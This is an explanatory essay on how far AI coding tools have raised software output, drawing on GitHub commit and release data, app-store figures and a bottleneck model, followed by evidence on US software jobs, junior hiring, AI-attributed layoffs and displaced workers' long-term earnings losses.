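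People often take up a new tool at the start of a busy stretch, which can make the tool seem to raise output more than it does. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on Docker, a tool without AI that packages software so that it runs on any machine. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if timing explained all of that increase, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents would remain.

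Demirer and colleagues also present their autocomplete estimate as consistent with the company trials, but the match is loose. The trials found gains of 26% in pull requests and 14% in commits, while Demirer and colleagues find 11% and 36%. The trials are noisy enough to explain a good part of the difference, but they don't show gains shrinking between commits and pull requests.

The 180% is an average of individual percentage gains, so someone who commits once a month counts as much as someone who commits all day. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. Weighting each quarter by the number of commits it started with gives a cumulative gain in total commits of very roughly 100% instead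 of 180%.

The gains were much smaller for anything closer to finished software.

| Weekly output, weeks 21–30 | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
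| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The 30% increase in releases excludes autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Counting only autocomplete and interactive agents, AI raised commits by about 145% and releases by 30%. The release estimates are also based only on the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

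Releases also vary in size. If commits go up by 145% and releases by 30%, the average release contains nearly twice as many commits. A team that publishes on the first of every month will show no rise in releases, however much it adds to each one. So the 30% may understate the growth in finished software, while the figure for lines of code surely overstates it, because agents tend to write longer code than they need to. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly, from app downloads and ratings. They cite He and colleagues (2026), who found that Cursor raised the speed of open-source projects in the short term but also the complexity of their code in the long term, which makes the code harder to change later.

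### Why unlimited code gives a finite gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases, in the order of the table. Production at each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as checking that output, fitting it together or deciding whether it is any good.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is high, a flood of code can make up for a shortage of review. If it is zero, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, and more code without more review adds nothing. When the earlier stage produces A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by this factor:

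G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the earlier stage delivers one percent more. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The formula becomes:

G = [0.75/A³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

As A grows without limit, 0.75/A³ approaches zero and G approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Unlimited code would thus produce only 59% more finished files. The next stage would turn those 59% more files into 32% more commits. The last two columns below apply the formula to each stage in turn.

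| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited code, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% |

Autocomplete roughly tripled the number of lines of code. In this model, going from three times as many lines to infinitely many would add less than half a percentage point to releases, so the tools of 2022 already provided nearly all the gain possible from faster typing alone.

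The ceiling is probably too low, because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, while a developer who saves four hours on writing code can spend them on review. Demirer and colleagues call this assumption a significant simplification and their estimates suggestive. They fit two numbers to five data points and assume that every stage works alike.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than the roughly 9% that the model predicts for tools that only write code. The likely reason is that agents also help at later stages, by grouping changes into commits and summarising them for reviewers. Gains made near the end of the process shrink less before release. The ceiling therefore rises as AI takes over more stages, and it would disappear if AI could do every stage without anyone checking.

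Something similar happens in office work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% cut, but just as long in meetings. They could answer email faster on their own, but needed the other attendees' cooperation to shorten a meeting.

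### AI-written code at the AI companies

The companies that make coding agents probably use them as heavily as anyone, and their figures run to autumn 2026. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, according to Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, although false statements in a securities filing carry legal penalties. A more serious problem is that the quantity of code overstates gains in finished software more than other measures do. The GitHub developers produced 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases.

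Anthropic's own engineers have given much smaller estimates of their productivity gains. In a late-2025 survey of 132 of them, described by the technology publisher O'Reilly, they reported a 50% boost. METR suspects that even estimates like these are too high. It guesses that engineers who take Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would once have skipped, like the dashboard.

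Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. This would be expected if people's time is the bottleneck, but AI progress also depends on computing power and on experiments that take weeks to run, so it's an imperfect measure of software output. DeepMind also has a reason to give a reassuring answer, because evidence that AI was speeding up its own development would attract regulators. The News International reported that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

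Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models, and none met the employee standard, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. When work meets two-thirds of the requirements, somebody still has to find what is missing, which may take as long as doing the work. Epoch doesn't sell a coding agent, but its staff chose the tasks and the standard, and they may be biased about whether a machine can do their jobs.

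### What users get

Demirer and colleagues also looked for the extra software in four marketplaces. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025 after a long decline, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

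For the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, the researchers added up the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps and extensions received in their first three months. The totals stayed flat on the Apple and Google stores and kept falling on Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

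They offer two explanations. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish an app without the testing and polishing that make it worth using. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited attention and find new apps slowly. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and cover barely a year of apps released since agents came into use.

Users could also benefit without using more apps in total, by switching to ones that suit them better. This is possible even though a rising share of apps have hardly any users, which Demirer and colleagues think rules it out. If 14% of new Apple apps reach ten ratings instead of 21%, the number reaching ten still grows when releases rise by more than half, and releases had at least doubled by April 2026. More people may have found a niche app they like, even with total use flat.

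The marketplace data also leave out most of the software where a gain might appear. The usage figures cover only newly released apps, not improvements to existing ones. They exclude enterprise software and programs that companies write for internal use, such as a hospital's new scheduling system.

Economists measure how much buyers benefit from a product by consumer surplus, which is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. An app that nobody opens has none, and the hours spent making and reviewing it are a cost. Consumer surplus rises when software improves or its price falls, even if people use it no more than before. But much consumer software is already free, so cheaper production can't lower its price. Commits and releases don't measure consumer surplus, so even if developers produce 30% or 180% more, people may not be better off by anything like that much.

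Some of the benefit may go to developers. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. Part of that may reflect easier or more enjoyable work, which output figures don't measure. METR considers the evidence weak because the answers were hypothetical and varied widely, with some people offering more than their whole estimated pay.

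Companies can also use the gain to employ fewer developers. If each developer can release 30% more software, a company that wants the same amount as before needs 23% fewer developers. Users would see no difference, and as with the ten specialists, society would gain only what the developers no longer needed went on to produce elsewhere.

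## What has happened to software jobs since 2022?

The United States has more software developers than it had when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but their number is growing more slowly than before. Companies hire far fewer of them each year, and early-career developers have the most trouble finding work. Researchers largely agree on these trends but disagree about how much of the change AI caused, because in 2022 software companies also faced higher interest rates, a new tax rule and the end of the pandemic boom.

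### The job market in late 2026

Surveys give very different totals for software developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), based on a survey of employers, gives 1,687,890 for May 2025, while Bessen gives 2.5 million for February 2026. Household surveys, in which people describe their own jobs, give totals closer to Bessen's, partly because the employer survey leaves out the self-employed. The employer figure also pools responses from November 2022 to May 2025, so a sudden fall in 2025 would barely change it.

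Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. That rules out a collapse by 2025, but employment could have stagnated after the 2022 hiring boom and still be above its 2021 level.

Computer programmers have done much worse. *Computer Programmers*, a careers page that repeats the bureau's data, lists 109,870 programmers for 2024, and the bureau's figure for May 2025 is 16% lower. The two estimates share two-thirds of their survey responses, so the newest responses must include far fewer programmers than the ones they replaced. Some of the programmers no longer counted probably do similar work under the title of developer.

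*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) measures hiring using records of job changes among 124 million professionals. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, tracks job postings.

| | Latest figure | Data end | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | May 2025 | 109,870 (May 2024) |
| Developers' mean pay | $148,100 | May 2025 | $132,930 (May 2022) |
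| Mean pay, all occupations | $69,770 | May 2025 | $61,900 (May 2022) |
| Software vacancies on Indeed (February 2020 = 100) | 72.5 | June 2026 | over 200 (2022 peak) |
| Software engineers hired in the US over 12 months | 113,000 | April 2026 | 239,000 (2022 peak) |

Developers' pay rose 11% in three years, slightly more than prices (about 10%) but slightly less than average pay (13%). The 2022 pay figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023). Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that the yearly growth rate of advertised pay for software jobs was volatile but trended upwards through December 2025.

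Software vacancies have partly recovered. They rose almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, and mid-2026, while vacancies in general fell 7%. But senior roles made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37% (some jobs were in both groups). The recovery may also be fading. Rachitsky reported in November 2026 that engineering vacancies at technology companies had grown only 2.5% in a year, compared with 15% in 2025 and 29% in 2024, and had fallen since March.

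Hiring can halve while employment still grows, because most hires replace people who leave. A company with 1,000 engineers that loses 20% of them a year and wants to grow by 5% has to hire 250 people. If only 8% leave and it wants to grow by 2%, it hires 100. The company still grows, and its existing engineers may not notice a change, but job seekers have 60% fewer openings.

Rachitsky also found that engineering vacancies rose 44% from January 2024 while hires fell 17%, and concluded that good engineers are getting harder to recruit. But his vacancy figure is worldwide and his hiring figure is for the US, so companies moving engineering work abroad would produce the same pattern. Vacancies for technology recruiters have risen nearly 300% since mid-2023, which is a hopeful sign for engineers because companies usually hire recruiters before other staff.

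Experienced people still seem to find work. Unemployment in technology occupations was 2.8% in July 2026, against 4.3% for all workers, according to figures from the industry association CompTIA reported by CBINEWS (2026), a Chinese trade publication. Among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering it was about 7.1%, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) reported in September in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*. They attribute the graduates' rate partly to the huge number of students who chose the subject during the boom.

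The wider American labour market is also weak. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Official forecasts for developers have become less optimistic too. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) was still publishing a projection of 15.8% growth in developer jobs from 2024 to 2034. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated in August, projects 10% growth from 2025 to 2035, still three times the average for all occupations.

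### Slower growth after ChatGPT

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) tried to separate what happened to people who write code from what happened to the industries that employ them. They define coders as workers in occupations that rely heavily on programming, including software developers, and estimate that coders make up about 3.7% of the workforce. The data come from a monthly household survey and run to around the end of 2025.

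They calculated how fast the number of coders would have grown if coders had kept a constant share of the staff in every industry. For example, if half of all coders work in banks and half in software companies, and other employment grows 2% in banks and 4% in software companies, the number of coders should grow 3%. If it doesn't grow at all, the three-point shortfall is specific to coding work and not the result of a weak industry.

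Coder employment grew 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards, a slowdown of about 3.9 percentage points. Slower growth in the industries that employ coders accounts for about 0.7 points of the slowdown, leaving 3.2 points. Crane and Soto found no significant slowdown in a comparison group of occupations with very little AI use. They estimate that there would have been about 500,000 more coder jobs after three years without the shock to coding work.

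Crane and Soto don't claim that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Most of those affected would have found other work, and some may have moved into jobs, such as management, that now use more of their coding skills. The estimate also excludes any jobs that higher productivity creates elsewhere. They found no break in coders' wages.

The result has two weaknesses. A statistical test dates the change in trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, although the gap doesn't become wide until mid-2024. Crane and Soto suspect that the test fails to separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI. The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance.

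A loss of 500,000 jobs is about 9% of all coding jobs. Based on the gains in GitHub releases, companies could have cut 23% if they wanted no more software than before. They may have cut fewer jobs because they used part of the gain to build more software. But many companies had barely begun to use coding agents by the end of 2025, so employment may not have fully adjusted yet.

### Fewer jobs for newcomers

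Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford study young workers using records from the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or is used for. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) presents their August 2026 revision, with data to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

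A 19% gap could arise if employment fell 11% in the exposed occupations and grew 10% in the less exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. The gap covers all exposed occupations, including accounting and customer service, not only software. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the researchers have found no clear effect on base pay.

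Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they cannot tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring still had the same direction but depended more on technical choices.

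Other facts support a role for AI. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so a software slump alone doesn't explain it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where AI mostly assists people. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites Tucker's work with government records at the US Census Bureau, which found a 12.4% decline for workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries up to mid-2025.

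*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 US firms up to early 2025. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment at the 10,433 adopters followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell about 9% relative to them over six quarters. Senior employment kept rising. Adopters hired fewer juniors, while the juniors they already had became slightly less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

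Adopters account for about 16% of the jobs in the sample. If they also account for about 16% of junior jobs, a 9% loss at these firms is about 1.4% of all junior jobs. The net loss is smaller if other firms hired some of the people adopters turned away. The method counts firms as non-adopters when staff use AI without an official project, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that in the 12 months after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for software developers with up to three years' experience fell 14–15% relative to those asking for four or more. There was no such fall in mechanical engineering. Employers also asked for more experience in jobs with the same title, and for problem-solving, communication and attention to detail.

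These declines were suspiciously fast, because AI in early 2023 could not do a junior developer's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger think employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do soon. Dismissing people is expensive, so a company that expects to need fewer juniors in two years has a reason to stop hiring them now. If the companies were too optimistic about AI, they may have to start hiring juniors again. Alternatively, something else may have caused much of the early decline. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research showing that employers demand more experience whenever jobs are scarce.

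### Two studies of Copilot and hiring

Two studies of companies' hiring after they bought GitHub Copilot found opposite results. In *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, Baird and colleagues (2026) used LinkedIn and GitHub data and found that firms with Copilot were 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month. The increase came mainly from entry-level hires. An early version of the study appeared in 2024, so its data probably end before coding agents spread.

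*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,425 large firms from January 2021 to June 2025. All already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a code management service that includes no AI. Each contract had a review date set before Copilot for Enterprise went on sale in January 2023, and GitHub's salespeople could use the review to offer Copilot. Firms with earlier reviews therefore tended to get Copilot sooner than similar firms with later ones, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

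Twelve months after a review, the share of firms with Copilot was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The logarithm of technical hires was 0.087 lower, a fall of about 8% averaged over all the reviewed firms. If the review affected hiring only by getting some firms to adopt Copilot, then that 19.3% of firms must account for the entire fall:

−0.087 / 0.193 = −0.45

e^(−0.45) ≈ 0.64

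Technical hiring at those firms was therefore about 36% lower. Raymond and Dillon estimate that hiring of junior software engineers fell about 45%. They found no detectable change in departures, total technical headcount, or hiring for systems and infrastructure roles, which involve less coding.

A 36% fall in hiring implies a much smaller fall in headcount, because firms in the sample hired only about 2.5% of their workforce each month. If the shortfall in hiring grew steadily from zero to 36% over a year, it would average 18%, and the firm would end the year with about 5% fewer technical staff than otherwise. Copilot could plausibly have saved that much work, even though it mostly suggested code. Averaged over all reviewed firms, the reduction in headcount would be only about 1%, which helps to explain why Raymond and Dillon couldn't detect it. Hiring could also recover once a firm had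 reached its new size.

The two studies probably disagree mainly because growing firms are more likely to buy Copilot. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, firms that eventually adopted Copilot increased their number of software engineers by 15.6% between 2021 and 2022, compared with 10.3% at other firms. This difference in growth can hide a reduction in hiring. For example, a growing firm might hire 110 engineers with Copilot when it would have hired 120 without it, while a slower-growing firm without Copilot hires 100. The Copilot user hires 10% more than the other firm, although Copilot reduced its hiring by 8%. When Raymond and Dillon directly compared adopters with other firms in their sample, Copilot appeared to raise the number of software engineers by 1.8%.

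The studies also measure different things. A firm can be more likely to hire at least one engineer in a given month and still hire fewer over the year. Baird and colleagues may also have more small firms in their data, and Copilot might lead a small firm to hire its first engineer by making software affordable to build.

Raymond and Dillon's design is better for isolating Copilot's effect, but their estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the fall in technical hiring runs from 3% to 65%, and the one for junior engineers from 1% to 85%. The estimate applies only to firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, and those firms (the 19.3%) may not resemble firms that rushed to buy it. The design would also fail if reviews affected hiring in another way, for example if firms reconsider their engineering budgets when they renew engineering software. Raymond and Dillon found no fall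 in hiring of accountants or financial analysts, which makes a general budget cut unlikely but doesn't rule out a cut to engineering alone. Most contracts run for a year, so checking whether hiring also dipped after reviews in 2021 and 2022 would help test this.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

Software had the largest boom and bust of any sector on Indeed. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), software was the only sector examined where vacancies more than doubled by 2022, but by February 2025 they were about 35% below their level five years earlier. Indeed economist Laura Ullrich, quoted by CIO Dive in November 2025, attributed part of the slump to overhiring after the pandemic. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that vacancies in AI-exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT came out.

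Crane and Soto found that employment in industries with many coders was exactly what one would expect from those industries' growth before the pandemic. Over-hiring is therefore enough to explain why the software industry stopped growing. It doesn't as easily explain why coders' share of jobs within the same industries then fell, unless companies had over-hired coders in particular.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which especially hurt young technology companies because many lose money for years and depend on investors. But the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior employment at AI-adopting firms reacts more strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates. Meng and Chen report that Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline among young workers to monetary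 policy.

A US tax change also took effect in 2022. Companies had been able to deduct the cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid it, but now had to spread the deduction over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers made no profit but still owed tax, because it could deduct only a fraction of the salaries in the first year. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the rule reduced research spending and another that found no reduction within firms. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025, but US companies still hired fewer engineers in the following months than in any year since 2022. The tax rule is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

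Offshoring is harder to rule out. Vault, a careers guide, lists it beside AI as a reason for the projected decline in programmers. If a US bank moves its coding work to India, it employs fewer American coders relative to its other staff, and Crane and Soto's method counts this as a shock to coding work, as it would if AI were the cause. Raymond and Dillon's data include firms' workers worldwide, so they shouldn't show a fall in hiring when jobs move abroad.

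Over-hiring and interest rates together probably explain most of the collapse in vacancies in 2022 and 2023. AI better explains the job losses among junior staff since 2024, which kept growing after those two shocks had faded.

### What the null results can rule out

Some studies find no effect of AI on jobs. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) examined vacancies at about a million US firms from September 2023 to November 2025 and found that firms and industries that used more AI did not post fewer vacancies. But it counted vacancies in all occupations together, so a firm that replaced ten developer vacancies with ten sales vacancies would show no change. Liu and Webber acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that every occupation is safe.

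According to Crane and Soto, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found little effect of generative AI on wages or employment in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard later found that employment had declined among young Danish workers, but according to Meng and Chen, the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use. This is evidence against AI as the cause, because if AI were replacing young workers, their employment should have fallen most where employers promote it.

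A finding of no clear effect may also mean that the data are too noisy to show one. Meng and Chen calculated how large an effect could have gone undetected in two such studies of US occupations. From late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or about 0.36 hours for each hour spent with AI. If employers cut jobs to match all the time saved, employment would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent with AI.

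Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale and found the data compatible with a fall in employment of up to 0.39%. The expected fall would be 0.36% if employers had turned every saved hour into fewer jobs. In a comparison by Chandar, the corresponding figures were 0.45% and 0.35%. Neither comparison therefore rules out that employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. With 1.4% to 2.2% of hours saved, that would mean 2 to 3.5 million fewer jobs in a workforce of 155 million. The same data are also compatible with no effect. Meng and Chen had to assume that AI saves time in proportion to an occupation's exposure, and they made some of their technical choices after seeing the results. Because 0.39% is close to 0.36%, slightly better data could settle the matter.

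The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the group RAISE US estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that the missing workers were never hired and that interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom may also have contributed to the shortfall.

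The fall of 700,000 was measured, but the 1.5 million is the gap between the roughly 31.9 million white-collar jobs that exist and the 33.4 million on the trend line, so it depends on the trend. The whole gap would disappear if white-collar employment had been due to grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before, for example because more people were retiring. The gap also covers all white-collar work, so it is little help in estimating how many of the missing jobs were in software.

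### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Several technology companies have announced that AI lets them work with fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examine such announcements in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* and argue that companies use AI as an excuse for job cuts, a practice known as AI washing. In February 2026 Block, which makes the payment app Cash App, announced 4,000 job cuts, which its founder Jack Dorsey attributed to AI and smaller teams. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

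In April, Snap laid off about 1,000 people, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, cited AI as the main reason. But Snap has lost money every full year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor had just campaigned for cuts. About 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division and covered many different roles, whereas cuts driven by AI would more likely have fallen on programmers across the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, news reports linked the cuts to its deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

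Survey evidence supports the charge that companies overstate AI's role in layoffs. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI or automation was a reason. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But a chief executive may like to tell investors that AI made staff unnecessary and prefer not to tell a state labour department the same thing, so the box probably understates AI's role.

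Some companies cut jobs because they expect AI to replace workers, which is different from using AI as an excuse. In a survey of over 1,000 executives for Harvard Business Review, 21% said they had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that executives believe misleading stories about AI. They may be right, but a worker laid off because her employer expects AI to replace her has still lost her job because of AI. Such a layoff can leave both her and the firm worse off, since the firm loses her work and gets no working program in return.

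Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about layoffs is consistent with the studies of hiring, and they cite one of those studies, by Hosseini and Lichtinger. Experienced staff know how a company's systems work, and dismissing them is expensive and bad for morale. A company that needs fewer people can shrink by not replacing those who leave, like the firm that let its ten specialists retire, so layoff counts miss most of the effect.

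### Other specialists and the next generation of students

AI affected online freelancers sooner than employees, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting jobs. Westby and colleagues cite evidence from a freelancing platform that demand for writing and coding fell sharply after ChatGPT came out, relative to demand for work that is harder to automate, and that the remaining jobs were more complex. Machine translation was good enough to affect translators' jobs years earlier. In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) estimated that it had prevented about 28,000 new translator jobs in the US between 2010 and 2023. As with junior developers, the loss was mostly in jobs that were never created.

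In customer support, AI assistants have made agents more productive, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 2034. Companies can also rely on AI too heavily, as the payments firm Klarna did before it began hiring people for customer service again in 2025. Support work is easier to automate than work on a large body of code because much of it consists of separate conversations with a clear end, whereas a mistake in code may only become apparent months later.

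Fewer students are studying computing in response to the news about software jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years, undergraduate programmes have lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes 27%. Enrolment had been growing quickly until recently, so large classes will keep graduating for another year or two into a market with few entry-level jobs. Hollingsworth and Forster report that most graduates eventually find work, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI and less often at large technology companies.

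The students who stayed away in 2026 would have graduated around 2030. If companies still want few juniors then, some people will have avoided a bad start to their careers. If companies stopped hiring because they expected too much of AI, they will be looking for junior developers just as fewer of them graduate.

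## What do displaced specialists lose, and how much can be made good?

The ten specialists in the example each went a year without pay and then earned 25% less than before. Those figures are hypothetical, but economists have found earnings losses close to 25% in the records of American workers who lost long-held jobs.

### Earnings after a mass layoff

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, followed 6,435 people in Pennsylvania who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 after working for them since at least 1974. Each firm had cut its workforce to at least 30% below its late-1970s peak, so most of these people had probably not left by choice. The study compared them with workers who stayed with a single employer through 1986.

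The method measures how the earnings gap between the two groups changed. People who left in the last three months of 1981 had earned $2,804 a year less than the comparison group in 1974–79 and earned $8,008 less in 1986, so losing the job cost them about $5,200 that year (in 1987 dollars). Their own pay had fallen by only $2,108, and the rest of the loss was growth in the comparison group's earnings over the same period.

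The losses began about three years before people left their jobs, partly because of temporary layoffs, and hardly shrank after the third year away. Unemployment accounted for at most a quarter of the total, and the rest came from lower pay in later jobs. If the losses lasted until age 65, their present value (what they amount to today, with later years counting for less) would be about $80,000, or 3.3 years of former pay.

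Workers with such long service were only about 18% of Americans who lost jobs in this way. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study a broader group. These were men aged 50 or younger, with at least three years in the job, whose employers had at least 50 staff and shrank by 30% or more. They were compared with similar men who stayed with their employers through the same year and the next two.

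| Who lost a job | Loss in first year | Later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-serving Pennsylvania workers, 1980–86 | 40% | 27% (fifth year) |
| Pittsburgh, 1982 | 50% | 34% (fifth year) |
| Philadelphia, 1985 | 28% | 19% (fifth year) |
| US men, during expansions | 25% | about 10% (years 10–20) |
| US men, during recessions | 39% | 15–20% (years 10–20) |

Comparing people who lost jobs with people who kept them probably exaggerates the loss, because some of those who lost jobs would have quit or been out of work later anyway. The Pennsylvania figures are also biased in the other direction. Jacobson and colleagues left out the roughly 25% of departing workers who never again had earnings in the state's records, since some had moved away or become self-employed. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points.

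Davis and von Wachter added up displaced men's losses over 20 years, discounting them at 5% a year. The average loss was 1.4 years of former pay for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years for those who lost them when it was above 8%. For a software developer on the average US pay of $148,100, that would be about $207,000 or $415,000. Measured the same way, each of the ten specialists in the example loses four years of pay, which is more than either average.

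It is too early to know whether people who lost jobs in the AI layoffs of 2026 will follow the same path, because most of the loss comes in the years after they find new work. National unemployment was 4.3% in July, which would put them in the group with smaller losses. But a specialist's prospects depend on the job market in her own occupation, and hiring of software engineers has been weak since the 2022 peak.

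Davis and von Wachter also tested whether the leading economic models of job search could produce losses this large. Even the most successful model produced less than a quarter of the measured loss. An economist who used these models to judge whether automation is a net benefit would therefore greatly underestimate what displaced workers lose.

### Why specialists lose more

Some of the skills an employer pays for are worth little to other employers. Suppose an engineer has spent eight years on one bank's payment system, and the bank pays her $150,000 because she can fix in an hour what would take a newcomer a week. Other employers would pay $120,000 for her general experience. If the bank closes her department, she loses $30,000 a year even if she starts a new job immediately.

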